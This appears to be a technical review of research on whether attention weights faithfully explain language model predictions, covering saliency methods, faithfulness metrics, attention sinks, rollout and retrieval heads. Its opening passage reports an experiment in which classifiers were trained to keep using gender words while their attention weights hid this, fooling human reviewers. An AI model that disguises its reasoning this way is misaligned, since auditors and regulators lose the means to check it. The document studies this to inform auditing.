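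One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data to encourage the networks to use gender words such as "she" and "Mr." An ordinary BiLSTM classified 96.4% of the biographies correctly and put 50.3% of its attention weight on gender words. A BiLSTM trained on biographies without those words classified 93.3% correctly. When training penalized attention to gender words, accuracy stayed at 96.4% while the weight on those words fell to 0.08%.

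Pruthi and colleagues found even clearer evidence in a second task, for which they labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns. A BiLSTM got 63.3% right without the pronouns and 100% with them. It still got 100% after training with the penalty had reduced the pronouns' attention weights to almost nothing, because the recurrent encoder had carried the information to neighbouring positions. The method also worked on BERT, a transformer. It failed in one case, when the task was to judge a film review with an irrelevant sentence attached and the impermissible words were the review itself. The BiLSTM's accuracy then fell from 76.9% to about 61%, though BERT's stayed above 90%.

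The researchers showed three graduate students 50 biographies from each version of the surgeon classifier, with the words shaded by attention weight. The students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the manipulated network's. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for showing what drove the predictions, not far below the 3.00 for the ordinary ones. The sample was small, but the students agreed almost perfectly. Highlights from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's scored only 1.00, because they usually put all the weight on one uninformative word. The manipulated weights were more deceptive because they stayed on words that could plausibly explain the prediction, such as "medicine".

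These networks did produce such weights, which answers the objection that no network would. But they were deliberately trained to hide something, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect. The ordinary BiLSTM put half its weight on gender words, and it was using them. The result matters mainly to auditors and regulators, who may not know how a developer trained a network. Instead of relying on attention weights, they would learn more by changing the gender words in the biographies and checking whether the predictions change.

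### Using saliency methods instead

By 2020 some researchers doubted that the debate was worth continuing. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observe that many papers in the debate aim, explicitly or implicitly, to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction. The explanation's intended user is often unstated but is typically the model's developer, who needs faithfulness far more than plausibility. Input saliency methods are designed to find the most important input words, and they usually follow the whole calculation from the words to the output. Attention weights describe one point along the way, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd to check attention weights against gradients when one could use the gradients themselves, which take a single line of code to compute.

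They distinguish sensitivity from saliency, which is an input's contribution to a particular output. The parcel charge is equally sensitive to distance for every parcel, but distance contributes 60 pence to the charge for a 20-kilometre delivery and only 3 pence for a 1-kilometre delivery. The simplest way to get saliency from a gradient is to multiply the gradient by the input.

Their argument works for the goal and user they specify, but the developer must still choose among saliency methods, and Neely and colleagues found that these can give very different rankings for a transformer. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge other limits. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange, even if the word was unimportant. A list with one score per word also can't show how words jointly affect the output.

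Studying what an attention component does inside a network is a different project from using its weights to rank words, so criticism of the rankings doesn't discredit that research. Most of the debate also concerned text classification, where attention is often dispensable, and the results may not carry over to translation, where attention matters more. When Pruthi and colleagues replaced learned weights with equal ones in an English-to-German system, its BLEU score fell from 24.4 to 18.5.

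Combining attention with gradients may work better than choosing between them. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) deleted the top-ranked word from each text and counted how often the decision changed. They used five kinds of encoder, including BERT. With the additive attention of the 2014 translator, ranking by attention weight changed 8.4% of decisions, ranking by gradient (again with respect to the weight) changed 8.2%, and ranking by the product of the two changed 11.7%. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a trained score that ignores context, and multiplied the word's contribution by it. The simplest version of this raised the product's figure to 14.0% but lowered that of attention weights alone to 7.3%, so the improvement in "attention-based explanations" depended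 on the gradients.

### Which changes should an explanation predict?

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies to assess whether an explanation is faithful to it. These proxies rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, and researchers' conclusions can vary with the proxy. Two common proxies are sufficiency, the drop in the model's score for its chosen class when only the words selected by the explanation remain, and comprehensiveness, the drop when those words are removed. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness scores suggest that the explanation is faithful.

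These can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives the review "superb, never dull" a score of 0.95 for being positive. It gives "superb" alone 0.90, "never dull" 0.85, and both "never" alone and "superb, dull" 0.50.

| Selected word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 |
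| "never" | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 |

"Superb" is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, because it is nearly enough to produce the classification by itself, but "never" is more faithful by comprehensiveness, because removing it overturns the classification.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between these two measures and also between each of them and a third, infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error when the importance scores are used to predict how changes to the input will change the output. They argue that requiring an explanation to reflect the model's behaviour leaves open which comparisons count, and that people have to decide this by what the explanation is for. One of their examples is the notice US lenders must send when they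 refuse credit, giving the principal reasons. Asking whether those reasons would have been enough for a refusal is different from asking whether the applicant would have got the loan without them.

The result also depends on how researchers remove words. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had seven language models classify texts, kept the 20% of words with the highest importance, and compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. When a Llama model judged whether one sentence follows from another, the words with the most attention beat 86.4% of the random selections if the researchers deleted all the other words, but only 42.6%, which is worse than chance, if they replaced them with words from unrelated texts. In 5 of 28 combinations of model and task, the choice between deleting and replacing decided whether attention passed the threshold for evidence of faithfulness.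 They also found no detectable correlation between faithfulness and overlap with the words people had marked as important, as one would expect if plausibility and faithfulness are different things.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions for faithfulness. Agreement requires that an explanation's scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes under a stated set of interventions. Validity requires that training prepared the model for those interventions. Gradients can fail on agreement, because the effect of a tiny change may poorly predict the effect of removing a word. Deletion can fail on validity if the model was not trained on texts with gaps. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained a language model on texts with many tokens masked, so that it learned to handle missing tokens.

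The shuffled weights of 2019 fail on validity because no classifier had trained with them, which is a more precise version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint. An attention weight of 0.4 on "waste" doesn't imply how much the output would change if "waste" were missing, so nobody can test the weight for agreement without first turning it into such a prediction.

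## Why can a large attention weight go with little influence?

A large attention weight can have little influence because of what happens inside the head that computed it. Researchers can correct for this using numbers from that head. In other cases, the reduced influence depends on the rest of the network.

### A large weight on a short vector

If a token's value vector has a length of 0.1, a weight of 0.9 turns it into a vector of length 0.09. A weight of only 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 gives a vector of length 0.5, more than five times as long. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, argued that analysts should measure this product instead of the weight alone. They write a head's output for position $i$ as

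$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Tokens can be compared by the length of the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after multiplication by the trained matrix $W^O$, which maps it into the residual stream.

Kobayashi and colleagues mainly studied BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages, each made of two paragraphs with a separator token after each one. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that BERT's heads often give the separator very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vector tends to be short where its weight is large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary words. A head that puts most of its weight on the separator therefore draws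 very little from its inputs.

For ordinary words the correction is smaller. Within a head, the vectors' lengths typically vary by about 22% around their average, which changes the order of two words only if their weights are fairly close. Rarer words tend to have longer vectors (the correlation with frequency rank is 0.75), while the weights have almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT reduces the influence of very common words through their value vectors, which a heatmap of the weights doesn't show.

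The same measure improved word alignment in a German-to-English transformer. Matching each English word to the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer. Matching by vector length instead reduced it to 25.0%, compared with 28.4% and 21.0% for two dedicated alignment programs. Much of the gain came from tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker, which had large weights but short vectors. This is good evidence that vector length helps distinguish real matches from large weights with little influence, though agreement with human alignments doesn't show how much a translation depended on any one word.

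Length has a limit of its own, because it measures what an item adds to the sum, and removing the item may do something else. Suppose we take item $i$ out of a head and let softmax share its weight among the others in proportion to their own weights. If the output was $y$, the new output is

$$y'=\frac{y-\alpha_i v_i}{1-\alpha_i},\qquad\text{so}\qquad y-y'=\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(v_i-y)$$

When an item is removed and its weight is redistributed among the others, the change in the output depends on how far the item's value is from the weighted average. If every item has the value 10, an item with a weight of 0.9 contributes 9 of the 10 units of output, yet removing it changes nothing. If that item instead has the value 0, and the remaining weight of 0.1 falls on an item with the value 10, the heavily weighted item contributes nothing, but removing it raises the output from 1 to 10. Anyone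 who says that an item has little influence therefore has to specify whether they mean erasing its content or removing it and redistributing its weight.

### Different weights, the same output

If three items have the values 0, 1 and 2, the attention weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an output of 1, so you can't tell from the output alone which weights produced it. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call attention weights identifiable if a head's output determines them uniquely, and work out when they are not.

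Suppose that a head combines $n$ tokens and that each value vector has $d$ numbers. Write the weights as a row $a$ and stack the value vectors in a table $T$ with $n$ rows, so that the output is $aT$. A different set of weights, $a+\tilde a$, gives the same output if

$$\tilde a\,T=0,\qquad \sum_j \tilde a_j=0,\qquad a_j+\tilde a_j\ge 0 \text{ for every } j$$

The first condition keeps the output unchanged, the second keeps the sum of the weights at 1, and the third rules out negative weights. The first two are $d+1$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns, so they have nonzero solutions whenever $n>d+1$. Softmax makes every original weight strictly positive, so scaling $\tilde a$ down far enough satisfies the third. In the example, $n$ is 3, $d$ is 1, and $\tilde a$ can be any small enough multiple of (1, −2, 1).

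BERT's heads use value vectors of 64 numbers, so for a text of 66 tokens or more, there are always other attention weights that would give the same head output. Longer texts allow more variation, and at 128 tokens the weights can vary in at least 63 independent directions without changing the output.

The result is less damaging than it sounds. The head did compute one particular set of weights, and someone with access to them can read them exactly. The proof also doesn't show that any query and keys would produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that requirement to its definition, which resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's earlier complaint about substituted weights. An item can also matter even when alternative weights exist. With weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) on the same three values, the output is again 1, but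 removing the third item lowers it to 0.33. The proof does establish that two heatmaps can differ in ways that don't affect the head's output.

Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4), which still gives an output of 1. When they applied this to BERT, the peak of weight on separators in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with the analysis by vector length.

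Effective attention weights no longer sum to 1 and can be negative, so they are harder to read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers another projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution. In BERT, effective attention also equals ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, so the correction would leave a weight of 0.9 on a very short vector unchanged. Measuring vector lengths, however, works for a text of any size.

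### Positions that hold more than one word

Both corrections concern the vectors at each position, and after the first layer each vector contains information from other words as well as its own. Brunner and colleagues used the sizes of gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each vector in BERT. The word at a position contributed a median of 30.6% of the vector there after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. After the twelfth layer, a different word was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

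The original word can still usually be identified from its final vector. A trained linear map from the final vectors back to the input vectors picked the right word from the sentence 93% of the time. When a late layer's heatmap shows a large weight on "road", the weight is on a vector from which "road" could still be recovered, so the label isn't exactly wrong. But most of the vector's sensitivity is to other words, and the head may be using the information it holds about those.

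A later study, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), included the residual path and the normalisation step that rescales each vector. It found that mixing between tokens affected the vectors less than attention patterns alone suggest. The two studies are hard to compare directly, since gradients from the input words also pass through the feedforward networks. Modest mixing can also add up across layers. If each layer preserved 85% of what a position held, only 14% would be left after twelve layers.

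### Tracing weights back to the words

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to undo the mixing by following the weights back through the layers. Their first method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer into one table of weights $W$. It then allows for the residual path by assuming that half of each vector comes from attention and half stays where it was:

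$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

The matrix $I$ leaves every position unchanged. Multiplying the tables of successive layers gives each input word's share in a vector at the top.

Suppose a network has two layers and reads two words, A and B. In layer 1, position A gives a weight of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to position B, and position B gives all its weight to itself. If the residual path counts for half of each new vector, position A then holds 0.6 of word A and 0.4 of word B. In layer 2, position B gives all its weight to position A. Half of its new vector therefore comes from position A and half from its own old vector, which contains none of word A, so word A's share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

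Their other method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow between the top position and each word. The only route to word A runs through pipes of 0.5 and 0.6, so it can carry at most 0.5. The two routes to word B can carry 0.4 and 0.5.

| Score for position B after layer 2 | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in layer 2 alone | 1 | 0 |
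| Rollout | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Flow | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The layer 2 heatmap shows all the attention weight on A, but both methods give B a higher score. Flow is computed separately for each word, so its scores need not sum to 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the model should rely on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, and correlated these changes with the attention scores.

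| Rank correlation with the effect of replacing a word | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in that layer alone | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The improvement over the plain weights is large at the top layer. But the plain weights of the first layer, where little mixing has happened, already reach 0.69, so a researcher who knew which layer to read would gain almost nothing from rollout. On a DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews, the final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for plain weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Neely and colleagues argue that a low correlation with gradients doesn't discredit a method, and by the same reasoning these slightly higher correlations don't favor rollout or flow. The comparison with replaced words is better evidence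 because it involves an intervention.

Much of rollout's weakness comes from its assumptions. By convention, it gives attention and the residual path equal shares, though the actual split differs between layers and tokens. It also averages the heads, so a head with little effect counts as much as one with a large effect. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, add that rollout leaves out value vectors, normalisation and feedforward networks, so a separator token with a large attention weight and a tiny value vector still gets a large score.

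Biccari and colleagues also explain why rollout can lose detail in deep networks. Each row of a rollout table lists the words' shares in one position's vector. Let $\kappa$ be half the sum of absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows. For the rows (0.30, 0.70) and (0.35, 0.65), $\kappa$ is 0.05. They use a classical theorem to show that, with $n$ positions, each row's absolute differences from the average row add up to at most $2\kappa(n-1)/n$. When $\kappa$ is small, rollout gives nearly the same ranking of words for every position. In their transformers, which predict people's ages from measurements of metabolism, $\kappa$ fell with depth. The theorem doesn't guarantee that $\kappa$ falls with depth in every network. A shared ranking also isn't evidence of learning, because multiplying such tables can produce one by itself.

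Rollout also produces the same map of an image whichever class the network predicts, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. *AtMan* (2023) introduced a method that manipulates attention and checks the effect on the prediction, and adapted rollout to models that generate text for comparison. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision at finding the relevant text was 23.1, against 73.7 for the new method. Flow wasn't in the comparison because it takes too much computation for a large language model. The computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a text multiplies it by 16.

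In a left-to-right model, both methods also favour the beginning of the text, because more positions can draw on early tokens than on late ones. Abnar and Zuidema foresaw this and suggested correcting for the number of tokens each position can see. That would not be enough for large language models, whose heads often put most of their weight on the first token anyway.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention weight but carries little relevant content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name, though others had earlier described "null attention" in language models. The sink is usually the first token, which in many models only marks the beginning of the text.

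Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads whose average weight on the first token was above 0.8. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, these were 46% of the heads in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. In the largest model, those heads alone put more than 60% of the model's total attention weight on the first token.

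The sink doesn't depend on what the token means. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a lower threshold of 0.3. They found a sink in 99% of the heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ordinary text, and in 91% on random tokens. The first token's value vector was much shorter than average, so a large weight on it adds little.

Removing the token, however, can have a large effect. Xiao and colleagues wanted chatbots to handle endless conversations by storing keys and values only for recent tokens. They measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text, on a Llama 2 model reading a long book. With the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. When they replaced those first four tokens with line breaks, it was only 5.60, so the model's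 predictions depended on having tokens at the start of the text but hardly on which tokens they were.

This fits the formula for removing an item. A sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value near 0 reduces the other contributions to a tenth of the size they would have without it.

#### Why models develop them

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks, the tokens that collect this uninformative weight, to softmax. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, and the first token is available to all later positions. Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training models with sigmoid attention, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. At one billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the error in predicting text rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. In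 smaller models, sinks came back when the researchers divided the sigmoid weights by their total, which made them sum to 1 again.

Another of their experiments shows that sinks depend on short value vectors. They gave each head an extra, artificial item with a trainable key and a value fixed at 0, so the item added nothing to the head's output however much weight it received. The sink moved from the first token to this item, which drew heavy weight in 73% of heads. When they fixed its value at a long vector instead, the heads mostly stopped attending to it, and the sink returned to the first token.

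Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads help a model because repeated mixing would make the tokens' vectors too similar, and a sink slows the mixing down. One head in Google's Gemma 7B responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the beginning marker, whose value vector is the shortest. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors without the marker than with it. In their own small models, sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and common after training on longer ones. They suggest that sinks may be necessary for capable models with long contexts. But the sigmoid models did nearly as well without sinks, so sinks may be necessary only in models that use softmax.

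*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of that claim for one artificial task. Each sequence contains a beginning marker, one trigger token and other tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker. Everywhere else it must output zero. The proof assumes that the model has only attention layers and that its error is close to zero even in the worst case. Under these assumptions, a one-layer softmax model must put nearly all its weight on the beginning marker at every position except the trigger. With more layers, at least one layer must do so at some position. This is because any weight left on ordinary tokens forces their values towards zero to keep the output at zero, which leaves the model nothing to average at the trigger. Attention that sets negative scores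 to 0 and doesn't normalise can solve the task without a sink. The task is much like what the apostrophe head does, but a real transformer also has feedforward networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

#### Sinks that do carry something

Deleting sinks from every heatmap and rescaling the rest can mislead, because some sinks do have influence. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use "sink" for any position that draws heavy weight from many others, and they found two kinds in vision transformers. In early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, others had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position, as if broadcasting information about the whole picture.

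The two kinds of sink look alike in a heatmap but respond differently to interventions. When a sink had a short value vector, setting that vector to zero made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary one, or blocking attention to the sink, disrupted the network's final vectors. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution did make a difference. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines sinks as uninformative tokens, so calling a broadcasting position a sink in that sense would assume, without checking, that its token is uninformative.

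#### Designs that reduce them

Su and colleagues group the remedies into gates, changes to softmax and trainable biases, among others. One change to softmax adds 1 to the total:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If two items both score −3, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. The altered version gives each about 0.045, so the head can nearly switch off. In a small model that Xiao and colleagues trained, this reduced but did not eliminate the reliance on the first tokens. Adding a trainable token at the start of every text worked better, but that token was designed to serve as an attention sink.

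Gates have drawn more interest since 2025. A gate multiplies a head's output by numbers computed from the input, so the head can output little without putting its attention weight on a token that has little effect. Ran-Milo notes that sinks do not appear in the gated attention that Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2025. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists gated attention alongside another 2025 design, by Bu and colleagues, which separates the value vectors from the process that forms sinks. Fesser and colleagues found that gates in their vision transformers eliminated the sinks with short vectors but increased the broadcasting sinks. Adding a separate pathway for information about the whole picture reduced the broadcasting sinks.

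A model without sinks has tidier heatmaps, but its weights aren't necessarily a better guide to influence. If a gate multiplies a head's output by 0.01, a weight of 0.9 on a relevant word has almost no effect. The 2015 image-captioning network had a gate of this kind, and its heatmaps didn't show the gate's value.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues described each attention head as two largely separate circuits. The query-key circuit determines where the head takes information from, and the output-value circuit determines what information it moves. The equation of Kobayashi and colleagues already shows this separation. In it, $\alpha$ comes from the query-key circuit and $f$ from the output-value circuit, and an attention heatmap shows only the query-key part.

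Suppose that the vector for "keys" is (3, 1), where the first number records what kind of thing the word names and the second is 1 for a plural and −1 for a singular. A head that helps choose between "is" and "are" might give "keys" a weight of 0.9 and have an output-value part that keeps only the second number, so that it adds (0, 0.9) to the residual path. If the weight stays at 0.9, replacing "keys" with "doors", whose vector is (7, 1), leaves this output unchanged, while replacing it with "key", whose vector is (3, −1), changes the output to (0, −0.9). The word therefore has no influence through this head under the first replacement and a large influence under the second, even though the weight is the same.

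Researchers can correct exactly for most of the causes described so far using a single run of the model. They can compute the length and direction of everything a head adds to the residual path, subtract weights that cancel, and read off any gate. For mixing in earlier layers, they have only approximate corrections, such as rollout. But measurements of the head don't show what happens later in the network. A later layer may add (0, −0.9) and cancel the head's output, or the last layer may ignore that direction. A second head may also supply the same information, so that removing the first changes nothing. To detect these effects, researchers have to change something and run the rest of the network. Dangal and Shakya (2026) did this with small language models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. Raising the weight on words such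 as "of" and "the" by 16–24% had mostly null or mixed effects.

### Two proofs about simple models

Bracket matching is a useful test because people know which bracket matters. After "[", the only closing bracket that can follow is "]", so a sensible algorithm would use the "[" and ignore any pairs already closed. In 2023 Wen and colleagues studied two-layer transformers that learn such sequences up to a fixed depth of nesting. For networks whose first layer supplies each bracket's type and depth, they worked out which second layers solve the task. The solutions vary so much that a single layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the network still gives the right answers.

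A large attention weight can have little influence when the contributions of the inputs it falls on cancel out. Suppose that "[" adds 1 to a count of open square brackets, "(" adds 1 to a count of open round brackets, and ")" subtracts 1 from the round count. Weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) on the three brackets give 0.8 for square and 0 for round, while weights of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) give 0.2 and 0. A later step that only checks which count is above 0 gets the right answer from both, although the second set puts 80% of its weight on the finished pair. Wen and colleagues also found widely different patterns in networks they trained in the ordinary way. Their result shows that we can't infer the algorithm from one layer's pattern without checking what the rest of the network does with it, but it doesn't imply that attention patterns never reveal an algorithm.

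In 2024 Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau compared attention weights with gradients and with LIME, which judges words by the effect of removing them. They used a text classifier with a single attention layer, which was simple enough for them to derive formulas for the explanations and compare them directly. The formulas are quite different, and the researchers conclude that gradients and LIME, despite their own limitations, capture more useful information than the weights do.

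Attention weights don't show the sign of a word's effect. Suppose "superb" and "dull" each have a weight of 0.4 in a review, with values of 3 and −2, and the remaining 0.2 falls on words with a value of 0. The score is 0.4. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1 after a word is removed, removing "dull" raises the score to 2, while removing "superb" lowers it to −1.33 and turns the review negative. A heatmap shades the two words equally because softmax weights are always positive and can't show the direction of an effect. This classifier has no earlier attention layer to mix the words and no later one to undo the result, so the weights can fail to match the effects even within a single weighted sum.

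## What do attention weights reveal about current language models?

Researchers can test whether a language model's output depends on what one position passes to another by blocking attention between the two and running the rest of the network. Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced this method, which they called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023).

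Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". The model produces its answer at the last position, "by", and information about Beats Music can reach that position from earlier ones only through attention. To block that route, they set the scores between "by" and the subject tokens, "Beats" and "Music", to minus infinity in every head of several neighbouring layers, which makes the weights 0.

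They ran the test on GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that it had completed correctly. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, such as "is owned", in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation (ownership) first and the subject afterwards.

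Even if blocking a route had made no difference, the subject could still have mattered. "By" might have taken information from "Music" in an earlier layer, or "owned" might have taken it and passed it on. Geva and colleagues blocked five or nine layers at a time to reduce such leakage, but they acknowledge that it can still happen.

They also found that much of the information "by" receives from the subject was not in the prompt. In GPT-2, the vector at the end of "Iron Man" came to encode related words such as "Marvel" and "Stark". When they switched off ten early feedforward networks at that position, the share of such words fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they switched off attention there. A large weight on "Man" is thus partly a weight on facts from the model's parameters. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds, however, that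 in Qwen-based models the early attention layers contribute more than the feedforward networks to recall at the subject's last token.

### Heads that copy and heads that retrieve

Some heads' weights are easy to interpret because the heads copy whatever they put weight on. In a text that contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", a copying head, usually called an induction head, puts a large weight on "Sally" at the second "Aunt" and makes "Sally" a more likely next word. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found such heads throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. Those in early layers mostly match identical tokens, while those in middle layers match more loosely. In one poem, a head linked "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the vowels rhymed, and made another line break more likely.

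Some attention heads, called retrieval heads, find a fact in a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them by hiding an unrelated sentence in a long document and asking the model about it. As the model wrote each token of the answer, they checked whether a head's largest attention weight fell on that same token in the hidden sentence. The head's score was the fraction of answer tokens for which it did. Only about 3% to 6% of heads averaged more than 0.1 over roughly 600 tests.

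They then disabled the highest-scoring heads to test whether the models depended on them. With the top 50 disabled, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the hidden-sentence test. Disabling random heads did much less damage. The difference was larger in Bayram (2026), *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, where disabling 87 retrieval heads in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect. Random heads may matter less only because they are in less important layers. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) controls for this in Qwen and Gemma models, and finds that removing retrieval heads does more harm than removing the same number of other heads from the same layers.

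Disabling a head removes everything it contributes, so these tests don't isolate its weights. Another of Bayram's experiments comes closer to doing so. Most current models encode position by rotating the numbers in queries and keys, some faster than others from one token to the next. When Bayram set the 32 slowest of 128 such numbers to zero in the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 0.18. Setting 32 random ones to zero left it at 0.98. Because this change affects the weights but not the values, the drop is good evidence that the weights themselves matter in these heads.

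It is less certain which heads belong on the list. Bayram used two methods based on attention weights to detect them, and the two lists shared only 22% of their heads in Qwen and 47% in OLMo. Disabling the whole group shows that the task depends on some of these heads, but it may not need all of them.

Retrieval heads matter only for some tasks. In a Mistral model, disabling them lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1% and harmed step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to refer back to the question. Disabling them made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes a training method that improves a model's handling of long texts by contrasting its normal responses with those it gives when its retrieval heads are disabled.

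### Learning how much each head should count

Training can determine which heads to trust, so nobody needs to choose them by hand. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave each head a coefficient and trained the coefficients to predict the effect of removing part of the text.

One of their examples is a report of an American football game, with a question about the shortest field goal that Neil Rackers kicked. As the model wrote about his three field goals, one head put large weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances. Two other heads put theirs on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. An average over all heads mixes these patterns together. With invented numbers for two heads and three sentences, the difference looks like this:

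| Sentence | Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 | Average | With coefficients of 1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The average ranks C first. If removing text had shown that head 1 is a good guide and head 2 a poor one, the learned coefficients would rank A first.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 texts. They made 32 versions of each text, each with a random half of the original tokens removed. They removed a token by blocking attention to it in every head and layer, which amounts to attention knockout on all routes at once. For a new text, the method needs only the attention weights and the learned coefficients.

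They tested the resulting scores in two ways. First, they removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how far the log-probability of the model's response fell. Second, they removed many random sets of pieces and checked whether the summed scores ranked the effects correctly. On versions of Llama, Phi and Qwen with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, the learned combination consistently beat both average attention and gradients. It did about as well as methods that remove text dozens of times for every new response, and took less than half the time of a single run of the model. Average attention did particularly poorly on the Phi model.

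Attention weights contain information about what a response relied on, but learning to interpret them took 64,000 runs with text removed. The large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi but spread across the layers of the other two models, so a researcher couldn't reuse one model's coefficients for a new model.

The method also adds up separate scores, which fails when pieces of text interact. If a report gives the 21-yard distance twice, removing either mention may change nothing, while removing both changes the answer. Two scores near 0 can't add up to the large effect of removing both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention contributes to the probabilities of all possible next words, so when "cat" and "dog" are both likely, some of the weight may fall on text that supports the word the model didn't output.

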